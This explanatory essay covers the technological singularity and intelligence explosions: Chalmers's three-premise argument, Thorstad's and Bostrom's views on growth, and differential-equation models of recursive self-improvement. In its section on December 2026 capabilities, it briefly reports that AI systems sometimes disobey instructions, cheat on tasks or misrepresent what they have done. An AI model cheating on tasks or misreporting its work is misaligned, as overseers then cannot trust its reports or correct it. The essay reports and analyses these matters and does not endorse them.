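# Whether AI can bring about a singularity or an Omega Point, and what more modest forecasts expect

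## What the terms mean, from human-level AI to the Omega Point

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technical progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), becomes so fast or so deep that history no longer helps predict what comes next. People have used the word this way since the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity" in the history of the human race. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam later wrote down the conversation.

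Some later writers expect AI to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Some expect it then to end ageing and copy human minds into computers, and a few expect intelligence to spread until it fills the universe, a final state known as the Omega Point. Many economists and AI researchers, however, think that even an AI as capable as a person would change economic growth, work and institutions at roughly the pace of earlier technologies.

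### Five outcomes of rising strength

Human-level AI does the intellectual work people do about as well as they do it. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones.

| Outcome | What happens | What it needs beyond the row above |
|---|---|---|
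| Useful AI | AI spreads through the economy as computers did, and growth stays within its historical range | AI that works well enough for people to pay for it |
| Human-level AI | AI does the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it | Skill that reaches past the tasks AI already does well to the rest of intellectual work |
| Intelligence explosion | Recursive self-improvement carries AI rapidly to far beyond human level | Improvements that keep coming fast although problems get harder and some inputs stay slow |
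| Transhumanist singularity | Ageing ends, computers run copies of people's minds, and people merge with machines | Bodies and brains that yield to engineering, and people who want the result |
| Omega Point | Mind or computation pervades and unifies the universe | Physics that permits it, and a civilisation that lasts and spreads |

Most of the disagreement is about the right-hand column. A firm can profit from a program that writes code even if that program can't run a clinical trial or settle a strike, so strong AI sales are weak evidence of human-level AI. Test scores are weak evidence too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI can do well on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, without making anyone more productive at real work.

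Whether human-level AI leads to an explosion depends on the rate of progress that follows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates two conditions that others often merge. AI research is automatable once AI can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining once AI systems can keep progress speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. A company could meet the first condition and still see its progress slow because new ideas became harder to find or a scarce input held up the rest of the work.

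The table ranks the terms by strength, but events need not follow that order. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because AI research is largely digital and has many clear measures of success. AI could then quickly get better at improving AI while remaining mediocre at much other paid work.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. In a question-and-answer guide published by the World Transhumanist Association, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) formally defines it as a movement that holds that it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, especially with technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. He also uses the word for the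 study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. The association, now called Humanity+, still includes both definitions in its statement of beliefs, *Philosophy*.

Desirability is a value judgement that no forecast about AI can settle. Possibility also depends on more than clever machines. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion very seriously, allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. For example, a trial of a drug against ageing may have to last long enough for its subjects to age.

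The dependence is also looser than it appears in the table. Bostrom uses "posthuman" for a being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it is no longer unambiguously human. A posthuman might be an AI, an enhanced upload (a working copy of a person's brain that runs on a computer), or a biological human who has accumulated many small improvements. Ordinary medicine might produce the last kind over a long time without an intelligence explosion, so an argument against the explosion is not necessarily an argument against very long lives.

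The Omega Point brings in cosmology. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave the idea a theological form and the physicist Frank Tipler a physical one. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil presents a similar idea in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005). He divides the history of the universe into epochs of physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a final epoch in which the universe "wakes up" as intelligence saturates the matter and energy around it. Kurzweil concedes that getting round the speed of light is highly speculative, though he sees hints that it may be possible. If it is not, filling the universe with intelligence would not unify it, because two computers a billion light years apart would need at least two billion years to exchange a question and an answer.

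### Three senses of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, distinguished three schools of thought behind the word "singularity" in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder one.

The oldest of them, the intelligence explosion, comes from the British statistician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good. Alan Turing had remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's own idea to 1959. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the well-known statement of it. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human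 intelligence would fall far behind. Good wanted such a machine soon because he believed human survival depended on it, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but closer on the method. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

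Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" through a 1983 magazine article and a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. In the paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biology. Vinge's singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded", whichever route leads there. He first noticed the effect among fellow novelists, who had once set their most extreme scenes millions of years ahead but now found that they could not see past a much nearer date.

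In the strong form that Yudkowsky describes, this horizon rules out all prediction, because knowing where the chess computer Deep Blue will move requires playing chess as well as Deep Blue. But a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will win. Vinge himself did not treat the future beyond the horizon as completely unknowable, since he spent much of his paper guessing at what might happen there, including human extinction.

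Kurzweil bases his prediction of a singularity on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of evolution, biological or technical, uses the methods of the last stage to build the next, so the pace keeps rising. He estimates that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The singularity, which he dates to 2045, is the period when technical change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth rates stay finite in his account, and only people who have not merged with their machines would see a break in history.

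An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. The "knee" Kurzweil writes of, where exponential growth becomes noticeable, therefore can't single out a particular date. Something else has to, such as the moment when machines match human thought.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's smooth trends through the arrival of superhuman AI and on to 2099 contradicts the strong form of Vinge's thesis, which rules out such predictions. It also contradicts the strong form of Good's, on which progress stops following the old curve as soon as faster minds take over the work. The distinction has not been followed very consistently, even by Yudkowsky. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Salamon and colleagues present "technological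 singularity" as just a later name for Good's intelligence explosion.

An example helps to distinguish the senses. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once, and the speed then stays constant. Twenty years would bring forty years' worth of discoveries. People would live through an enormous change, with cures and materials arriving in half the expected time.

Good's sense does not apply here, because the better AI that arrives sooner does not speed up research again. There may still be recursive self-improvement, since Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses that term broadly enough to cover a feedback loop that only multiplies the speed of progress, or one whose gains quickly die out. Vinge's sense does not apply either, because he saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of a singularity and the example contains none. A forecaster in this world could keep her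 models and simply read the forecast for 2066 as a forecast for 2046. Vinge described a somewhat similar world without a singularity, in which hardware was very powerful but nobody could push it any further, a golden age that was also "an end of progress". The example is better than that, since discoveries keep coming at the doubled rate.

The example partly fits Kurzweil's sense of the term. Change is faster than it used to be, which is his core claim, and he expects one doubling in a single decade. But his law predicts another doubling in each of the next two decades. After thirty years, research should run at eight times its original speed, while in the example it still runs at twice its original speed.

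Public statements also use "singularity" in different senses. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, and described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description is close to Kurzweil's core claim, and it could be true even if Good's intelligence explosion never happens.

### What counts as an intelligence explosion

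"Intelligence explosion" is the most technical of these terms, but recent papers define it differently. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) use it to mean that AI capability goes to infinity in finite time. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) defined it for the 25 researchers they interviewed as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capability grows exponentially and the process eventually sustains itself without human intervention. The interviewees used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way.

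Exponential growth is very different from growth that reaches infinity in finite time. If capability doubles every year, it is about a thousand times higher after ten years but never becomes infinite. If instead the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit inside two years, and the equation gives infinite capability at the end of them. This is called singular growth. It is a property of the equation, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. They expect the equation to stop fitting before then. The wording that Field and colleagues used falls awkwardly between exponential and singular growth, since capability would grow faster than an exponential if each round of improvement brought at least the same percentage gain and the rounds kept getting shorter.

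Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, whatever the shape of the curve. A one-off tenfold speed-up, which would fit three years of advances into less than four months, could meet that definition without sustaining itself. Definitions also differ in which parts of the process AI has to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by software alone from one that also needs better chip technology, and from one that needs both of these and better chip production.

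Here, an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability, driven by recursive self-improvement, to far beyond human level. This is closest to Chan and colleagues' usage, which requires the rise to be fast, but it adds the requirement that AI end up far beyond human level. The growth may be exponential or faster, even if only briefly. "Singularity" on its own means the turning point in history that such an explosion, or runaway technical progress more generally, is supposed to bring. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) relates the terms similarly, with recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state.

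### What AI systems can do in December 2026

AI already performs many tasks at human level. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of only a few seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI systems have solved a research problem in AI safety better than human experts, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. But their abilities and reliability are uneven. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging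 tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

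## The argument that human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion

Good argued that a machine cleverer than people would design still better machines, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied a step Good had left unstated. If people built the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it can design something better than the best machine people can design, and therefore better than itself. The next machine can do the same, and if each machine does so, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. Good called the first of them "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

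This argument implies that each machine would improve on its maker, but not by how much or how quickly. Loosemore and Goertzel note in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that Good's idea concerned how an explosion begins more than how far or how fast it later goes. The improvements could shrink with each generation, and machine intelligence might then level off just above the human level.

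### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rewrote the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ (superintelligence) is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a rise from AI+ to AI++ over thirty years would still count as "soon after".

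Each premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Chalmers deliberately avoided defining it as anything that prevents an explosion, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

### The first premise: human-level AI

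Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise, one from the brain and one from evolution. The brain, like other organs, appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey laws. People should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its inner workings closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. An emulation that behaved like a person would be an AI.

Several philosophers and scientists deny that this could work. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that people outdo any machine, and Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. Chalmers answers that the AI need not be a conventional computer. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but if those processes are physical, engineers could in principle build something that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an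 emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, because a mindless system with superintelligent output would change the world just as much. He cannot rule out that something non-physical drives human behaviour and resists copying, though he sees little evidence for it.

The argument from evolution is that a process with no foresight produced human-level intelligence, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that our own existence does not show that intelligence evolves easily, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Octopus intelligence, which evolved separately, is better evidence because the questioner's existence did not depend on it. In *The Singularity: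 A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers accepts that such doubts leave the evolutionary argument in a secondary role.

Today's AI came about through machine learning, which neither argument describes but which Chalmers also listed as a possible route. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. AI's current abilities support his first premise better than his own arguments did, but they are still too uneven to establish it fully.

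### The second premise: better than any human

The case for the second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. It could still help indirectly if people ran the copies on faster hardware or altered them. By contrast, programmers can keep improving a learning algorithm and can also run it for longer.

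An opponent could reply that nothing can be much more intelligent than a person, or that people can build systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers thinks either limit would be a strange coincidence, since evolution had no reason to stop near the maximum. Selmer Bringsjord made a more technical argument that no ordinary computer can create a system of a higher computational class. Chalmers points out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, which leaves plenty of room for improvement within it.

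A newer objection is specific to language models, which learn from text that people wrote and are the method companies now use. To surpass people, the argument goes, a model must eventually learn mostly from its own output. In January, Zenil (2026) argued in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that such training makes a model worse.

He describes training as a loop in which each new model learns from a mixture of data, with a share α of fresh real data and the rest from the previous model's output. When α is zero, rare material disappears. If a model produces some unusual fact once in a thousand samples, a set of a thousand samples has about a 37% chance of missing it. In the simplest case, where the next model just reproduces the frequencies in its training set, a lost fact never returns. Errors also build up, because the pull of real data, which draws the model's averages back towards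 the truth, vanishes as α shrinks towards zero, leaving the averages to drift at random. Using an ensemble of models that learn from one another only delays these problems, because the models reinforce the errors they share.

The conclusion applies to a closed loop, and AI developers don't have to close it. Even the January version exempts systems whose ground truth is built into a formal, executable environment, such as a game with set rules. A revised version from later in 2026 drops the claim that every self-training system collapses. It accepts that a model can improve itself by submitting proofs to a sound proof checker, timing the code it writes, playing against itself or running experiments. A system could do all of these without human help.

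The revision also reports a small experiment in which a program tried to work out 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of ones and zeros, from the first eight digits. Over 14 rounds, it added more digits to its evidence. When it supplied those digits from its own best guess, it predicted the rest of the string with 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. With true digits from random positions it reached 99%, and with true digits from the positions where it was least certain it reached 100%. Its theory fit the evidence it had accepted perfectly in all three conditions, so that fit was no sign of progress. The improvement is unsurprising, since the checker supplied correct answers. The more useful result is that the program found the rules sooner when it chose which digits to check, taking about five rounds on average compared with seven for random positions.

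Part of the objection still stands, and it adds a condition to the second and third premises. AI systems have to improve against a test that they do not control and that remains a good test as they get better at passing it. Zenil warns that a system may learn to exploit an imperfect measure of success. It is easy to check that code runs faster but much harder to check that a new model has better scientific judgement, and an explosion would need a lot of that second kind of improvement.

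### The third premise: amplification

Chalmers's third premise makes Good's argument precise. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s, so that δ is 1.1 if AI₁ is 10% more intelligent. Under the premise, each system creates another at least δ times as intelligent as itself. After enough repetitions, the systems exceed any given level of intelligence.

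The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If intelligence grows by a steady 10% per generation, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times its starting level. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence never gets more than about 21% above its starting level. Drew McDermott raised this possibility as a flaw in the logic. Chalmers replied that the argument already stipulates a minimum gain per step, which is correct but leaves open whether real systems would achieve that gain.

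Chalmers's positive evidence is brief. He suggests that a 10% increase in relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs worth far more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, who had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Chalmers also doubts that designers would get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes things worse, because they can jump to a quite different design.

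Chalmers relies on increasing speed to justify the words "soon after." If computing speed doubles with every two years of a designer's work, and the designers run on the computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last. This growth is singular, reaching infinite speed after four years. Chalmers combines it with a 10% gain in intelligence per generation, and adds that physical limits would stop the process. The combined argument depends heavily on speed. By the forty-ninth generation, when intelligence has risen a hundredfold, the machines would have to run more than 500 trillion times faster than the first. Without any speedup, the same 49 generations would take 98 years, which is hard to describe as "within decades."

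A teacher in Chalmers's audience in Berkeley pointed out that Good's reasoning seems to work for teaching too. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suspects that the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because human brains have a limited capacity. A defender of Good's argument can reply that machines differ in both respects. They clearly differ in the second, since engineers can enlarge a computer, but whether they differ in the first depends on whether the proportionality thesis is true.

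### What is supposed to explode

The argument so far treats intelligence as a single quantity. Many people deny that such a quantity exists, or that one scale could rank both humans and machines. Daniel Dennett adds that any measure people devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers replies that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, and that an explosion in it would matter.

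He also restates the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. This version applies to any ability G, such as programming, that meets two conditions. People can create a system with more G than they have, and an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. If people can build a system that programs 10% better than they do, that system can build one at least 10% better than itself, which is at least 21% better than people, and so on. G explodes, and so does any other ability H that always increases when G increases enough.

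This removes the need for a single scale, but it raises the question of how closely the abilities people care about, such as doing science, curing diseases or winning wars, follow programming ability. Chalmers admits that this question is open. His best answer is that G need only raise the ability to *create* systems with H. For instance, better designers may not be happier themselves, but they may be better at creating happy beings if they want to.

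The AI researcher Marcus Hutter drew a related distinction between faster thinking and greater intelligence. A chess novice who gets a thousand times longer for each move will play better, but may still lose to a grandmaster who has only seconds. And if everything in a simulated world sped up equally, its inhabitants would notice nothing. Chalmers agrees that the boundary is hard to draw. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. He therefore treats speed, together with the number of AI systems, as a fallback in case intelligence hits a ceiling. But faster thought alone would not have produced the Manhattan Project's uranium and plutonium, and much of the project's effort went into plants to produce them.

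### Defeaters

Chalmers sorts defeaters into situational and motivational ones. Situational defeaters are disasters, such as a world war or an accident with self-replicating machines, and shortages of energy, money or other resources. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of resources, but expects there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. Motivational defeaters are unwillingness and active prevention. People might decide against building AI+, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might refuse to create successors because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw successors as a threat.

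Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely obstacle, though he doubted that prevention could last indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not block AI+, because a foreign power would then probably build it first.

The exception for defeaters makes the conclusion safer but less informative. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that the line between lacking a capacity and lacking the circumstances to use it is blurry, and that resource limits could count as either. Suppose AI systems could design a far better chip but had to wait ten years for factories. If the wait counts as a defeater, his conclusion still holds even though no explosion happens in those ten years. A forecaster would have to account for defeaters like this one.

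### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Chalmers thought the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators examined it. The philosopher David Thorstad later examined it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the next step, which he takes to be the claim that machine intelligence would grow exponentially or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calculates that a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years.

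Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960, the fitted curve reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He gives five reasons to expect a similar slowdown in AI.

His first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means improbable before one looks at the evidence, so this reason sets the standard of proof, and much of its force depends on the other four reasons.

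The second is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. The number of approved drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. His main example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell about 18-fold, and the industry kept up the pace of doubling only by putting in vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad allows that AI researchers might handle a huge stock of existing knowledge better than people do, but this would not make the remaining good ideas less scarce.

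His third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't change, the whole runs only ten times faster. Improving hardware means mining materials, building factories and supplying power, and a single slow step can hold up the rest. The fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more densely makes chips harder to cool. These limits guarantee that growth eventually stops, but they don't show that it stops anywhere near the human level.

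Fifth, intelligence may rise far more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

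This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had warned that any argument of this sort can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. His warning weakens his own case as much as Thorstad's, since neither has a scale on which 10% more intelligence has an agreed meaning.

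### Chalmers's and Bostrom's evidence

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's Turing example is a single data point from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries still lay ahead and nobody denies that returns can be high. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not show that design ability rises with intelligence. If Chalmers means only design ability, the example requires Turing's machines to have had some, which isn't obvious. Nor is it clear that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These criticisms succeed, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little support, but they do not show that it is false.

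Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a more detailed argument. Its central formula is a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does the design work, so that effort rises in step with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, perhaps at a modest rate. To get an explosion within months, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for each further unit. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

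Bostrom suggests that improvement could get easier because people could quickly refine the first brain emulation, give an AI much more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds all of these plausible but sees no reason why they would take AI to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that an AI might cross a threshold beyond which it improves itself through general reasoning. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions just restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

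Bostrom's remaining support is historical. If roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, each doubling would have added twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance would have been falling. But the 18-fold figure shows that effort grew greatly, and transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence. Thorstad concludes that the record points to rising recalcitrance, which is his most damaging criticism because Bostrom used the same record to argue that recalcitrance was falling.

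Thorstad's verdict became milder between draft and publication. In his 2022 working paper, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and the case for the hypothesis "surprisingly thin", and recommended "very low credence" until better evidence appeared. In the published abstract, he calls the assumptions "undersupported", and he now recommends "low credence". He still writes that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial, but adds that others may disagree. "Undersupported" fits his arguments better, since most of them show that the hypothesis's proponents have not made their case.

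### Diminishing returns without a slowdown

Progress doesn't have to slow down just because each improvement is harder than the last, since the number of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. Critics made this point in a forum discussion of Harris's 2024 summary of the paper. They noted that in standard models of economic growth, growth can accelerate towards infinity even though ideas get harder to find, as long as AI can replace people at most useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. More workers then find more ideas, which raise output and allow the economy to add still more workers.

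The Moore's law figures illustrate the mechanism. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years while chip capacity doubled every two years, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. The number of human researchers grew just fast enough to keep the pace steady. If AI systems had done the research, and every doubling of chip capacity had let twice as many of them run, the workforce would have doubled each time the job became 14% harder. Each doubling would then have taken only about 57% as long as the last. This calculation leaves out factories, electricity and other inputs that can't be doubled at will, so the bottlenecks Thorstad describes may matter more than his pond analogy.

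A defender of the paper replied in the same discussion that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, since one can always overcome them by assuming stronger growth. He lists them as one of five reasons for doubt and asks for a strong positive argument that growth will be strong enough. The defender also distinguished accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. An economy that moves from 2% a year to a steady 10% shows only accelerated growth.

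That defence is fair to the paper, but it makes the outcome depend on who has the burden of proof and how improbable an explosion seemed to begin with. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) respond to the demand for positive evidence. They spend about half the paper answering philosophical critics and the rest presenting data on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth should occur. They conclude that the hypothesis deserves serious attention, which is a more cautious claim than that an explosion is likely.

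### The premise now in dispute

In 2010 many sceptics rejected the first premise, which is much harder to do now that AI does so much expert work. The second premise remains unproved, because no system yet surpasses the best people at everything, but few participants in the debate think human ability is the upper limit. Chalmers also observed that the sequence need not begin at the human level if some system is good enough at improving AI.

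The dispute is therefore mainly about the third premise, and specifically about the proportionality thesis. AI's growing share of the work at AI companies does not settle it, because in Bostrom's terms that share adds to optimisation power but is little evidence about recalcitrance. Settling it would require evidence on whether each generation of AI improves the next by at least as much as the previous generation improved it, and whether this continues after the easy gains have been made.

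## The growth equations: when self-improvement accelerates and when it fades

The proportionality thesis is a claim about rates: how much faster AI improves once it is better. Researchers usually write such a rate as a differential equation, the standard tool for feedback loops in physics and economics. The most common form is

dA/dt = k·A^p

A measures AI's capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast A rises, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly a better AI speeds up further improvement.

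When p is 0, A rises by the same amount each year however good the AI becomes. When p is 1, A rises by the same percentage each year, so growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage rises as A does, and growth is singular, meaning that A becomes infinite at a finite date. In each case, a doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes 12 months.

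| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold rise | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 31 years | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 11 years | Percentage growth keeps falling |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 4.4 years | Infinite after about 15 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 1.9 years | Infinite after 2 years |

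An exponent slightly above 1 makes little difference for years. At p = 1.1, a 32-fold rise takes 4.4 years instead of 5, and observers with rough data might not notice the acceleration. An explosion within months would therefore require p to be well above 1, or a very short first doubling.

### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

Several recent models of self-improvement adapt an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

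dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In Jones's original, A is the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. It is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery or get in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each time A doubles, the percentage growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve falls by about 29%.

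If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, growth can't even stay exponential. Jones suggested that technology had nevertheless grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow, which increased the number of researchers.

AI could play the part that population plays in Jones's account. Suppose AI systems do research as well as people, and let A now stand for their computational efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power yields. The supply of labour is then L = C·A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

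dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the first equation, with p = 1 + λ − β. If C stays fixed, p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so growth is singular if the extra labour from each improvement more than offsets the extra difficulty of the next.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for Forethought, instead use the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Jones's equation r equals λ/β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when p is above 1. But the same r can correspond to different values of p. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is again 1.2 but p is only 1.05, so growth accelerates more gently. A forecaster can therefore use r to determine whether growth accelerates in this model, but not how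 sharply.

Because A measures efficiency, the quantity of AI labour explodes while each worker remains only as able as the first. Ord therefore cautions that this is not really a model of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent.

### Estimates of the return to research

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the Moore's law figures, for example, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was roughly 5.

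For AI software the evidence is much weaker. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) present estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the estimates range from below 1 to above it, and they stress that the measures of research input and output are very imperfect. Eth and Davidson's historical estimates, like others, imply that ideas in AI software get harder to find, so progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed and AI gave them no help. They argue that AI's help could reverse this slowdown.

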